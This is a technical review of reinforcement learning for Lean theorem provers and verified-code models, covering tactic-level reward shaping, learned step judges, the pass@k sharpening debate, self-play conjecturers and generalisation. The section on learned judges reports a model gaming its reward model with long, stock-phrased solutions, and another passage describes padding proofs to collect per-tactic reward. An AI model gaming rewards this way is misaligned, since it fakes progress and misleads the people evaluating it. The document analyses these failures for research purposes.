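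The reward in that last stage was still 1 or 0. Ren and colleagues chose problems that were hard but solvable for the prepared model and sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 problems per iteration. Early in training they also penalised proofs that left out the lemmas in the model's own plan. They say the penalty improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2 per cent of the miniF2F validation problems, which were part of the curriculum. On the test problems, which Ren and colleagues kept out of training, the large model solved 82.4 per cent with 32 attempts and 88.9 per cent with 8,192. These scores are for the finished system, so they don't show how much the subgoals contributed. The same large model solved 73.8 per cent with 32 attempts when it wrote proofs without reasoning first, but it also used only about a ninth as many tokens.

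Splitting a theorem into subgoals requires a model that can already plan the proof. The prover can never finish a plan that includes a false subgoal, and splitting doesn't make the proof easier if the last subgoal is as hard as the theorem.

### Using Lean's errors to score individual tactics

Tan describes a Lean proof as compiling or not, "with no partial credit". This is true of the final verdict, but Lean's front end also reports which tactics caused errors. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turn those reports into a score φ for every tactic:

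- If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic scores 1.
- If Lean rejects the proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05.
- The tactic with the first error and all those after it score −0.1.

Later tactics get the lower score even if Lean reports no error in them, because the model wrote them as a continuation of a broken proof. The method then adds the tactic score to GRPO's usual advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic:

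advantage at the first token = (r − μ) / σ + (φ − μ)

Here r is the verdict on the whole proof, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the verdicts in the group. All other tokens get only (r − μ) / σ. The first token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `apply` or `intro`, and the choice of tactic largely determines what follows.

In a group of four proofs with one accepted, μ = 0.25 and σ ≈ 0.433. At the start of a tactic, the advantage is 1.73 + 0.75 = 2.48 in the accepted proof. In a rejected proof, it is −0.58 − 0.30 = −0.88 before the first error and −0.93 from the error onwards, a difference of only 0.05 between a valid step and a faulty one.

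When all four attempts in a group fail, the usual advantage is 0, so the tactic scores provide the only signal. Valid steps score −0.05 and faulty steps score −0.1, so "partial credit" here is only a smaller penalty. The model therefore learns to avoid every step it tried, and to avoid faulty steps twice as strongly.

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 theorems, with four attempts at each. They tested them on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. The percentages solved within 64 attempts were:

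| Training signal | STP-Lean, miniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 17.7 |
| Verdict only | 57.9 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 | 57.8 | 18.5 |

On ProofNet, STP-Lean scored the same with the plain verdict as with the combined signal, and neither beat the untrained starting point. The combined signal's largest advantage over the verdict was 1.3 points on miniF2F, or about three of its 244 problems. Kim and Yun give spreads of up to 0.8 points for these results, but the spreads don't appear to cover repeated training runs. With 32 attempts, the combined signal led by about one point in every comparison. This consistency suggests a small real benefit, but the experiment is too small to establish one.

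It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from knowing where the error occurred. Kim and Yun also trained STP-Lean with the same score of −0.1 for every tactic in a rejected proof, which removes that information. On miniF2F, this version solved 57.7 per cent of problems with 32 attempts, compared with 57.1 per cent for the full method, and 58.7 per cent with 64 attempts, compared with 59.2 per cent. Much of the gain on miniF2F may therefore come from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic. On ProofNet, the version with equal scores was about one percentage point worse, or roughly two problems out of 186.

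The method needs almost no extra computation, because Lean already produces the error reports when it checks the proof. Each training run took less than a day on four GPUs.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Lean can confirm that a tactic is legal, but not that it brings the proof closer to completion. Kim and Yun give an example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problem is to find all functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Their trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. Lean reported an error at `omega` because the tactic can't handle an unknown function. The earlier steps received the milder score, even though the approach could not have worked.

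If a trainer rewarded every tactic that ran without an error, the model could earn reward without finishing a proof. Suppose a proof earns 1 if Lean accepts it, plus 0.1 for each error-free tactic. A complete four-step proof earns 1.4, while repeating a trivial fact 30 times earns 3 without proving the theorem. Kim and Yun's negative scores avoid this problem, but when a proof exceeds their 15-second limit, its tactics score 0, which is higher than either score a tactic can get in a rejected proof. Taken literally, this rule slightly favors a timeout over an error. The difference is small, and average proof length remained stable during training, so it probably had little effect.

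Potential-based shaping rewards progress without changing which attempts score best. Kim and Yun cite a 1999 result on this method by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. A function Φ assigns a value to each partial proof, and the reward for each step is the change in Φ. Suppose Φ starts at 0.1 and rises to 0.4 after a promising step, and the attempt then fails. If Φ is 0 at the end of every attempt, the two changes are +0.3 and −0.4, for a total of −0.1. An attempt that fails at once also totals −0.1, so the promising step does not increase the total reward for a failed attempt.

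The changes add up to the same total for every attempt at a given theorem, so if GRPO compared only total rewards, four failed attempts would still tie. The changes help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps and Φ estimates progress well. Kim and Yun use the theory to motivate their scores but claim no guarantee. In their scheme, the same opening tactic can score 1 in one attempt and −0.05 in another, depending on what follows, so the scores don't come from a single Φ.

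### A learned judge for groups that all fail

VeriGate works on solutions in ordinary language, without Lean, and takes its step scores from a process reward model, a neural network trained to judge individual steps of a solution. The network can in principle recognise a valid but pointless step, which Lean's error reports can't identify, but it may misjudge steps. Agrawal and colleagues therefore use its scores only when every attempt in a group has failed. If the group contains at least one success and one failure, they train with ordinary GRPO.

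Each step in an all-failure group gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. VeriGate then subtracts the group's average from this sum and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with verdicts.

The table gives the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the separate results that Agrawal and colleagues report:

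| Training signal | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 24.8 |
| One learned score per solution, replacing the verdict | 10.0 |
| One learned score per solution, in all-failure groups only | 26.7 |
| Learned step scores, replacing the verdict | 21.7 |
| Learned step scores, in all-failure groups only (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Both kinds of learned score made the model worse than plain GRPO when they replaced the verdict, but better when they were used only in groups where every attempt failed. This restriction made much more difference than scoring each step separately. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20 per cent, which is the mean of the relative gains on the six benchmarks. The average gain is 3.0 percentage points, and more than two thirds of it comes from one benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points.

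The drop to 10 per cent occurred because training with the learned score in place of the verdict raised that score quickly but hardly changed the share of correct answers. The solutions that received undeservedly high scores tended to be longer, with more steps, a tidy structure and repeated stock phrases. A second process reward model, which was not used in training, gave these solutions very low scores.

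VeriGate's own formula may also favour longer solutions. If step scores lie between 0 and 1, the sum over later steps is larger when more steps remain. Suppose a group has a four-step solution and a two-step solution, and the network scores every step 0.5. The sums are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for the longer solution and 1 and 0.5 for the shorter one. The first step then has an advantage of 1.72 in the longer solution and −0.16 in the shorter one, although both steps have the same score. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the sums in a group by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged, but the proof doesn't cover differences in length.

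VeriGate also did little for the hardest problems. On problems still unsolved after one pass of ordinary GRPO, about 1.6 per cent of answers from models trained with VeriGate were correct, no more than with the learned score alone. The method requires running a 7-billion-parameter judge during training, which is larger than one of the two models being trained. Adapting it to Lean would require a judge for Lean proofs, and Kim and Yun know of no large collection of Lean proofs with step-by-step labels to train one on.

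### When denser rewards are worth having

These results don't support a general rule that more detailed rewards work better. For Leanabell-Prover-V2, Ji and colleagues also tried a more detailed reward based on Lean's feedback, but went back to a simpler one. The clearest success is the obligation ratio for Dafny programs, which greatly improved code generation but barely improved annotation repair.

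One possible reason for the difference is the share of informative groups. Kim and Yun's provers could already solve more than half of miniF2F, and a prover trained on well-chosen problems gets mixed verdicts in most groups, so partial credit can add little. It can help more when every attempt fails in nearly every group. But those groups have no accepted proof to correct a misleading score, so a trainer needs to check that higher partial scores eventually lead to more accepted proofs.

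## Does training on verdicts find new proofs or only repeat likely ones?

A checker can reward only proofs that the model already produces. According to the sharpening hypothesis, training on the checker's verdicts therefore mainly makes the model more likely to produce proofs it already tended to find, and may make rare correct proofs less likely. The trained model would need fewer attempts on familiar theorems, but would prove fewer theorems than the original model when both are given many attempts.

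Suppose a model proves one theorem with probability 0.9 per attempt and another with probability 0.01, and training changes these to 1.0 and 0.001.

| | Easier theorem | Harder theorem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.82 |
| After training | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Training helps when the model gets only one attempt. With two attempts the original model is slightly ahead, and with 100 it is far ahead, because it then has a 63 per cent chance of proving the harder theorem, compared with 10 per cent for the trained model.

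The model can get worse at proving the harder theorem because of training on other theorems. Most groups of attempts at the harder theorem contain only failures, so it rarely affects training, but updates from other theorems still change the shared parameters. If most of those theorems can be proved with a single arithmetic tactic, the model will try that tactic more often on all theorems, including one that needs induction.

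### GRPO neglects rare proofs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, tested the hypothesis in Lean. They started from the supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and trained it with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model did much better than the starting model with up to 16 attempts, but fell behind it as attempts rose towards 512.

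To improve results with many attempts, training has to make rare proofs more likely. If training multiplied every success rate by 1.2, a theorem with a success rate of 1/2 would gain 10 percentage points at pass@1, but its pass@512 would stay at almost 100 per cent. A theorem with a success rate of 1/512 would gain almost nothing at pass@1, but its pass@512 would rise from 63 to 70 per cent.

For 800 training theorems, He and colleagues ranked the attempts in each group by their probability under the starting model, then measured how often training had made the correct ones more likely. Training usually raised the probability of the likeliest correct proofs but almost never that of the least likely, a pattern they call rank bias. GRPO's formula gives equal credit for raising the probability of a common proof and a rare one by the same percentage, so they suspect the bias comes from the optimiser,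 the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes.

Their correction, the unlikeliness reward, takes a little credit away from correct proofs that the model already favours:

r = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G)

R is Lean's verdict, G is the group size, and the most likely attempt has rank 0. Suppose Lean accepts two of eight attempts, the most likely and the least likely. Their rewards are 0.75 and 0.97, and their advantages are 1.42 and 2.00, whereas ordinary GRPO would give both an advantage of 1.73. Rejected attempts get a reward of 0. The system skips groups where every attempt got the same verdict, so it never trains on rarity alone.

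Taking several optimisation steps on each batch also helps. Common proofs soon reach GRPO's limit on probability changes, so the later steps act mainly on rare ones. Each extra step adds about 70 seconds to a batch that otherwise takes about 190 seconds.

During the single pass through the training theorems, the model met each theorem only once. The numbers it proved within 32 attempts were:

| Training | Theorems proved, out of 9,600 |
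|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO with three steps per batch | 8,006 |
| GRPO with the unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| GRPO with the unlikeliness reward and two steps per batch | 8,065 |

On the held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward improved results when the model had many attempts at each theorem and worsened them slightly when it had only one or two. The corrected runs also had a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model. In a control run, that penalty alone stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but did not improve results substantially, so most of the improvement came from the other changes.

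The benefit looks smaller outside this set. After a longer run on 11,000 theorems, the corrected model solved 50.6 per cent of miniF2F with 128 attempts, compared with 49.2 per cent for the starting model and 51.2 per cent for DeepSeek's own version, trained with ordinary GRPO. The held-out theorems were probably not new to the starting model, because DeepSeek had used their source collections in supervised training. Nearly all of these provers' proofs are under 512 tokens, and He and colleagues caution that GRPO may behave differently in models that reason at length.

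### DeepSeek's contrary result

DeepSeek's team had drawn a more favourable conclusion about the same prover. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, reported that GRPO improved results at every number of attempts, and they called this a genuine gain in capability. The percentages solved before and after reinforcement learning were:

| Attempts | miniF2F, before | miniF2F, after | ProofNet test, before | ProofNet test, after |
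|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 15.9 | 18.2 |
| 3,200 | 53.3 | 54.9 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| 25,600 | 55.8 | 58.4 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 102,400 | 57.4 | 60.2 | | |

On miniF2F the trained model stays ahead even with 102,400 attempts, but by only seven problems out of 244. On ProofNet its lead disappears, as the sharpening hypothesis predicts. The choice of theorems may partly explain the disagreement with He and colleagues. Xin and colleagues trained on about 4,500 theorems that the model proved at a moderate rate, whereas He and colleagues used a set in which the starting model could already prove 80 per cent of the theorems.

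*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) examines how varied the trained model's attempts are. The model proved 42 miniF2F theorems within 32 attempts and no more within 64, but prompts that suggested different proof structures kept producing new proofs. So the model could write proofs that plain sampling missed. However, Xin and colleagues' figures imply about 122 theorems with 32 attempts, so the conditions must have differed considerably. One known difference is that the 2026 paper used a lower sampling temperature, which makes attempts more alike.

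### The dispute over final answers

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from outside formal proof. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with final answers, programming problems with unit tests, and visual reasoning problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a training run they carried out themselves, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent with one attempt (pass@1) but fell with 256 attempts (pass@256).

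Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. On the hardest AIME problems the base model solved, they found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge, and for four of six with the trained model, so guessing explains some of the successes but not most. Lean avoids this problem because a proof has to be valid to pass.

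Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model. The base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. It also gave the trained model's answers low perplexity, which means it assigned high probability to their tokens on average. But the perplexity test covered only two problems, and a small difference in perplexity can mean a large difference in the probability of a whole answer. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, a perplexity of 1.21 instead of 1.20 makes the base model about 4,000 times less likely to write it.

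By contrast, a distilled model, which learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Further training therefore does not always lower pass@k.

In the 2025 paper *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if it continues long enough and covers diverse tasks. Their evidence, like that of Yue and colleagues, comes from automatically graded tasks rather than formal proofs. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) tries to reconcile the two positions with a theorem. According to the theorem, the base model must overtake the trained one as attempts increase if training lowers success rates across a well-populated range of very hard problems, and otherwise it does not. In the opening example, the curves cross because training lowers the success rate on the harder theorem from 0.01 to 0.001. Had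 that rate stayed at 0.01, the trained model would have led at every number of attempts.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model began solving some problems that it had failed in all 256 initial attempts, but it stopped solving a growing number of others, so the gains did not show in the average. Some of these changes could be chance. A problem with a success rate of 0.002 will remain unsolved after 256 attempts about 60 per cent of the time, and two tests of an unchanged model would disagree about it nearly half the time. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers restricted updates to the hardest problems, those with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

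*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the base model solved but the trained model no longer solves. Much of the gain from the paper's own training method came from avoiding such losses. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) treats a crossover as a sign that training has moved probability from some problems to others, rather than as a limit on what the model can learn.

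The learning rule may matter too. *CoRPO* (2025) cites an experiment in which penalising only wrong answers improved pass@k for every k, while reinforcing only correct ones reduced diversity. Expert iteration reinforces only correct attempts, so it would be especially prone to sharpening if this result carries over to Lean.

### Rewarding unfamiliar proof states

One way to find rarer proofs is to reward exploration. Xin and colleagues did this in RMaxTS, a tree search that runs when the prover is in use. The search affects which proofs the system finds but does not change the model's weights.

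1. The model writes a whole proof, and Lean checks it.
2. If Lean reports an error, the system cuts the proof there and adds the valid tactics to a tree of proof states.
3. The search picks a state in the tree, and the model continues the proof from it.
4. The attempt earns 1 if it adds at least one new state to the tree, and 0 otherwise.

Until the search finds a complete proof, this novelty reward is its only guide. At each state, it picks the option with the highest value of

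W / N + √(2 ln T / N)

where N is the number of times it has tried the option, W is the reward the option has earned, and T is the number of tries of all options at that state. Suppose the search has tried one option 30 times and reached new states in 24 of them, and tried another 10 times with two successes. The scores are 1.30 and 1.06, so it returns to the more productive option. New states become harder to find as the tree grows, so the actual formula also gives older tries less weight.

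With 3,200 generated proofs per problem, the search solved 55.0 per cent of miniF2F and plain sampling from the same model solved 54.9 per cent. With 102,400 proofs per problem, the search solved 62.7 per cent and plain sampling 60.2 per cent, a difference of six problems. That gain cannot all be credited to the novelty reward, because the search also reuses valid partial proofs and shows the model Lean's current goals. A new state is also not necessarily useful, since adding an irrelevant fact creates one.

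### Provers that invent their own theorems

A fixed set of theorems eventually stops producing useful verdicts. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the example of a training set containing 100 provable theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Once a prover has mastered the 100, no small improvement will let it prove the conjecture. The paper therefore proposes that provers generate new statements as well as prove them. AlphaProof's variants provide such new statements for one target problem at a time.

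Dong and Ma (2025) built a system, Self-play Theorem Prover (*STP*), that does this across a whole training set. The shortage can become severe. At one point in a run with Isabelle, another proof assistant, the model attempted 2.5 million proofs of statements it had not yet proved, and only 131 were correct.

In STP, one model acts as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer reads a proved theorem and a lemma from its proof, then writes a related statement. From the theorem 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it produced the generalisation 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and trains on the accepted proofs of conjectures it proves less than half the time.

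The conjecturer trains on its own conjectures that the prover proves at least once but in at most a quarter of attempts. The proof must use the given lemma, which discourages unrelated statements. Dong and Ma discard the fifth of these conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement, to exclude those that are hard only because they are cluttered. They weight the rest to resemble the unproved theorems in the original dataset, because the conjecturer could otherwise end up producing only one narrow type of problem.

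In Lean, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5 per cent of LeanWorkbook, a collection of machine-translated problems, while the best earlier system had proved 13.2 per cent. The earlier system differed from STP in other ways, but STP also improved faster than expert iteration when both had the same number of attempts.

STP's results on miniF2F are strong evidence against the idea that training can only make already likely proofs more likely. STP started from the same supervised model that He and colleagues used, which solves 57.4 per cent of the problems with 102,400 attempts. With only 3,200 attempts, a version of STP that did not use the miniF2F or ProofNet validation problems in self-play solved 61.1 per cent, and the full version solved 65.0 per cent. The gains on ProofNet were much smaller. With 3,200 attempts, the full version solved 23.9 per cent,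 compared with 21.0 per cent for the starting model. It proved only 8 of PutnamBench's 644 problems.

The original statements also limit further progress. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the LeanWorkbook statements still unproved and judged 13 unprovable, often because an assumption was missing. They estimate that even a perfect prover could prove only 39 to 69 per cent of the collection. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes two weaknesses in the method itself, that conjectures still tend to cluster on a few topics despite varied seeds and that the constantly changing data can make training unstable. To avoid that instability, Dong and Ma produce their final model by retraining from the starting model on the supervised data and self-play's correct proofs of harder statements.

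*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) models how far such a system could go by representing theorems as points in a network. It links two theorems if every prover of a given type has nearly the same chance of proving each. If the success rates of linked theorems differ by at most 0.05, every neighbour of a theorem with a rate of 0.10 has a rate of at least 0.05. A conjecturer that moves along these links always gives the prover a theorem it can sometimes prove. A theorem that no chain of links connects to the known ones would stay out of reach.

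### Self-play for verified code

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to Rust programs in Verus. A proposer writes new specifications, and a 3-billion-parameter solver tries ten times to write a verified program for each. The solver trains by expert iteration, on at most one accepted program per specification. The proposer, whose weights stay fixed, is shown earlier specifications labeled from "easy" to "impossible" based on the solver's latest success rate, and is prompted to write a new one at a chosen level.

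The percentages solved, compared with expert iteration on the original specifications alone, were:

| Test | Expert iteration, pass@1 | Self-play, pass@1 | Expert iteration, pass@10 | Self-play, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus, the original specifications | 34.5 | 65.6 | 63.4 | 80.1 |
| MBPP, held out | 11.0 | 25.3 | 31.2 | 41.5 |
| HumanEval, held out | 11.0 | 16.2 | 20.0 | 23.1 |

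Raising the number of invented problems per round from 4,000 to 32,000 increased pass@1 on the original specifications from 59.5 to 74.3 per cent. Spreading the same total over more rounds also helped, since the proposer could adjust to the improving solver. With 1,000 problems in total, one round gave 21.0 per cent and five rounds gave 42.3 per cent. Verification mattered most, because training on all programs, including those Verus rejected, cut pass@1 roughly in half on all three tests.

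The proposer controlled difficulty only loosely. The solver succeeded in 55 per cent of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36 per cent at problems meant to be hard, with wide variation within each level. Removing the difficulty labels lowered the average score by only a relative 5.6 per cent. On HumanEval, the gain at pass@10 was not statistically significant. Wilf and colleagues also stop at ten attempts, so their results cannot show whether self-play reached programs that the starting model would have missed in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

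### What would show that a proof is new

A language model normally gives every finite text a probability above zero, so no proof is strictly impossible for it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct answer after an astronomical number of attempts. Researchers therefore have to set a threshold for calling a proof new, such as a success rate below one in a million for the starting model.

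Pass@k with a realistic k can't show that the starting model's success rate is below one in a million. If the model fails 1,024 times in a row, the result rules out only success rates above about 0.003, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about 3 million failures in a row.

Researchers who have the starting model's weights can calculate the probability it gives to the exact proof that the trained model found. A very low probability suggests that training found a new proof but doesn't establish this, because the starting model might write the same argument with different variable names or a different order of steps. Its chance of proving the theorem is the sum of its probabilities for all the proofs the checker would accept, so the probability of one proof is only a lower bound. If the model reasons before it writes a proof, the sum must also include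 every line of reasoning that could lead to each proof.

A fairer test of training gives the starting model as many attempts as the trained model used in training and evaluation together. Polu and colleagues came close to this with their inequalities by giving the starting and retrained models the same number of attempts. The theorem should also be absent from the training data, and fresh samples from both models should confirm the difference. In Lean, researchers can also list the lemmas each proof uses and compare them between models. If the trained model repeatedly proves theorems with a lemma that never appeared in millions of the starting model's attempts, it has probably learned more than a preference for its old proofs.

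## Does skill learned from a checker carry over to other problems?

A prover rewarded when Lean accepts its proofs might learn to do mathematics in general, or only habits that suit its training problems. Its skill could carry over to unseen problems of the same kind, to harder or more abstract mathematics, to other formal languages and libraries, and to informal reasoning or ordinary code. The best test compares the same model's results on unseen problems before and after this training. Such tests are rare, and most of the evidence comes from comparisons of finished systems that differ in many ways.

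### Unseen problems of the same kind

Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, tested the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 before and after its reinforcement learning stage. With 32 attempts per problem, the number of competition problems it solved in miniF2F's 244-problem test set rose from 205 to 214, but the number it solved among ProofNet's 186 undergraduate problems rose only from 40 to 42. With eight attempts, the number it solved on ProofNet fell from 33 to 31. The gain on competition problems hardly extended to undergraduate mathematics, although changes of two problems could easily be chance.

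Training on one subject can help with another. *OptProver*, a prover for optimisation theory, solved 31 ProofNet problems on the first attempt, compared with 21 for its base model. It did no worse than the base model on miniF2F.

*Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) trained a model on tasks from 141 Lean projects and tested it on 27 others. The share of complete proofs rose from 11 to 20 per cent. Testing on separate projects is stricter than testing on random held-out theorems from one library, because theorems in the same project share definitions and style. But the model learned from existing formalisations, so the result doesn't show what a checker's verdicts would add.

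Scores on older benchmarks probably overstate how well provers handle new problems. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) found that widely used Lean training sets cover the types of problem in the miniF2F test set well. The base model for *ProofOptimizer* was trained on formal statements from miniF2F, ProofNet and PutnamBench, paired with their informal versions. A prover built on such a model may have memorized the statements, even if it was never trained on the proofs.

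For *MathAdv* (2026), experts reworded problems without changing the underlying mathematics. Most models solved the original but failed the reworded version more often than the reverse. Memorising the problems would produce this pattern, but so would relying on familiar wording, and the number of cases is small.

miniF2F also has faulty statements. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), some were impossible to prove and others were easier than the original problem. Every prover tested scored lower on the corrected version. That isn't evidence of memorisation, since many corrections made the problems harder.

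### Harder and more abstract mathematics

In July 2026, the French company Mistral AI released Leanstral 1.5, an open model that learned partly from Lean's verdicts. In one training environment it had to prove or disprove a statement, revising its attempt after each error message. In another it edited files in a Lean project. The announcement, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), gives these results:

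| Benchmark | Contents | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | School and olympiad competition problems | 100 |
| PutnamBench | 672 problems from the Putnam competition | 87 (587 problems) |
| FATE-H | 100 algebra problems at honours or graduate level | 87 |
| FATE-X | 100 algebra problems at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond | 34 |

A perfect score on miniF2F is possible only with corrected statements or if disproofs count, so Mistral presumably did one or the other.

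Difficulty alone could explain the sharp drop between the two algebra benchmarks, FATE-H and FATE-X. In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) gave doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra two and a half hours for five problems in ordinary language. The participants solved 73 per cent of the FATE-H problems and 21 per cent of the FATE-X problems. That is a drop of 52 points, compared with 53 for Leanstral. The comparison is loose, because the participants had little time and didn't have to write Lean.

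Gaps in mathlib may also contribute. The statements of 38 FATE-X problems need definitions that mathlib lacked when Jiang and colleagues wrote the benchmark. A prover must prove basic facts about these new objects before using them. But even if Leanstral failed all 38, it must also have failed at least 28 of the other 62.

The third possible cause is a shortage of training data. The Leanabell team obtained 890,000 formal statements by translating problems from two large collections of competition-style mathematics, and advanced commutative algebra has no comparable source. To separate this cause from difficulty, researchers would have to train on similar amounts of both kinds of mathematics, and Mistral reports no such experiment.

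In 2025, the best of the eight models that Jiang and colleagues tested solved three FATE-H problems, and none of the eight solved any FATE-X problems. Leanstral's scores are much higher, but they don't measure how much its training transferred. The earlier models wrote each proof in a single pass of at most 64,000 tokens, whereas Leanstral can check and revise its work. Its results also depend heavily on its token budget. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 44 PutnamBench problems at 50,000 tokens per attempt, 493 at 1 million and 587 at 4 million. Mistral also doesn't report how the model performed before reinforcement learning.

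### Other definitions and other formal languages

Mathematicians often define their own objects instead of using mathlib's. Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TaoBench*, measured how much this affects provers. They took 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I*, which builds much of analysis from scratch, and restated each one with mathlib's definitions. Human experts checked that the two versions were equivalent and corrected 33 of the translations. The specialised provers had 128 attempts at each exercise and the general-purpose models had eight:

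| Model | mathlib's definitions (%) | Tao's definitions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 69.3 | 41.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 70.7 | 37.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 72.7 | 49.3 |
| Kimina-Prover, 8B | 50.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.7 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0 | 47.3 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers, which lost an average of about 26 points, generalise poorly. But the general-purpose models also lost about 17, which suggests that Tao's versions are harder to prove in Lean. Two equivalent statements can need proofs of very different lengths. For example, mathlib already has theorems about limits of sums and products, while the prompts for Tao's versions supply the definitions needed to state the exercise and may omit useful facts about them. The provers' larger loss is consistent with overspecialisation, though the difference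 in attempts makes the two groups hard to compare.

Skill can also transfer between proof assistants. *ProofWala* (2025) found that a model trained on proofs in both Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) outperformed models trained on either language alone. Some of the Rocq theorems that only the joint model proved had close counterparts in its Lean training data. Translating whole proofs remains difficult. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) cites a benchmark on which GPT-5.5 succeeded on the first attempt in 36 of 696 translations between proof assistants.

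Neither result involves a reward from a checker. The closest test that does is the experiment by Ma's team, in which training on Dafny roughly doubled a model's success at writing verified code in Verus but hardly changed its success at annotation repair.

Even a new version of the same library can break a proof, for instance by renaming a lemma. Researchers usually avoid the problem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* used Lean 4.9.0 for three provers because the provers' developers had used that version. *RLMEval* (2025) is a benchmark of 613 theorems from six research projects, and its software supports 41 versions of Lean. There seem to be no published controlled tests that give one prover the same theorems under two versions.

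### Informal reasoning and ordinary code

Liang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, compared a 7-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover with the general mathematics model it started from. On informal problems with final answers, the prover did worse:

| Test | Base model (%) | Prover (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, one attempt | 83.6 | 78.7 |
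| AIME 2024, one attempt | 16.7 | 11.0 |
| AIME 2024, 16 attempts | 46.7 | 40.9 |

Liang and colleagues attribute the loss to rewards that depend only on whether Lean accepts the proof. Their experiment can't establish this, because this small prover learned by imitating a larger one, and any narrow fine-tuning might have caused the same loss.

Supervised training can severely impair a model's tool use, as Goedel-Prover-V2 shows. Its base model called external software tools correctly in 89.4 per cent of tests, and the finished prover did so in almost none. The version from before reinforcement learning already failed to use a search tool when instructed, so rewards based on Lean's feedback were not the original cause. Chung and colleagues then trained that version on 100 examples of searching mathlib during a proof. Its score on general tool use rose to 83.8 per cent, although the examples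 involved only Lean. Most of the ability had therefore survived the earlier training, even though the prover had stopped using it.

Jiang and colleagues examined the informal arguments that models write before their Lean code. Mathematicians judged 71 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's arguments on FATE-H correct, but only 39 per cent of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's. Both models come from the same base, but R1 was trained for general reasoning and Prover-V2 for writing Lean proofs. Prover-V2 did about as well as DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's ability to find and repair its own mistakes. Learning to write Lean proofs apparently gave Prover-V2 no comparable benefit in informal mathematics.

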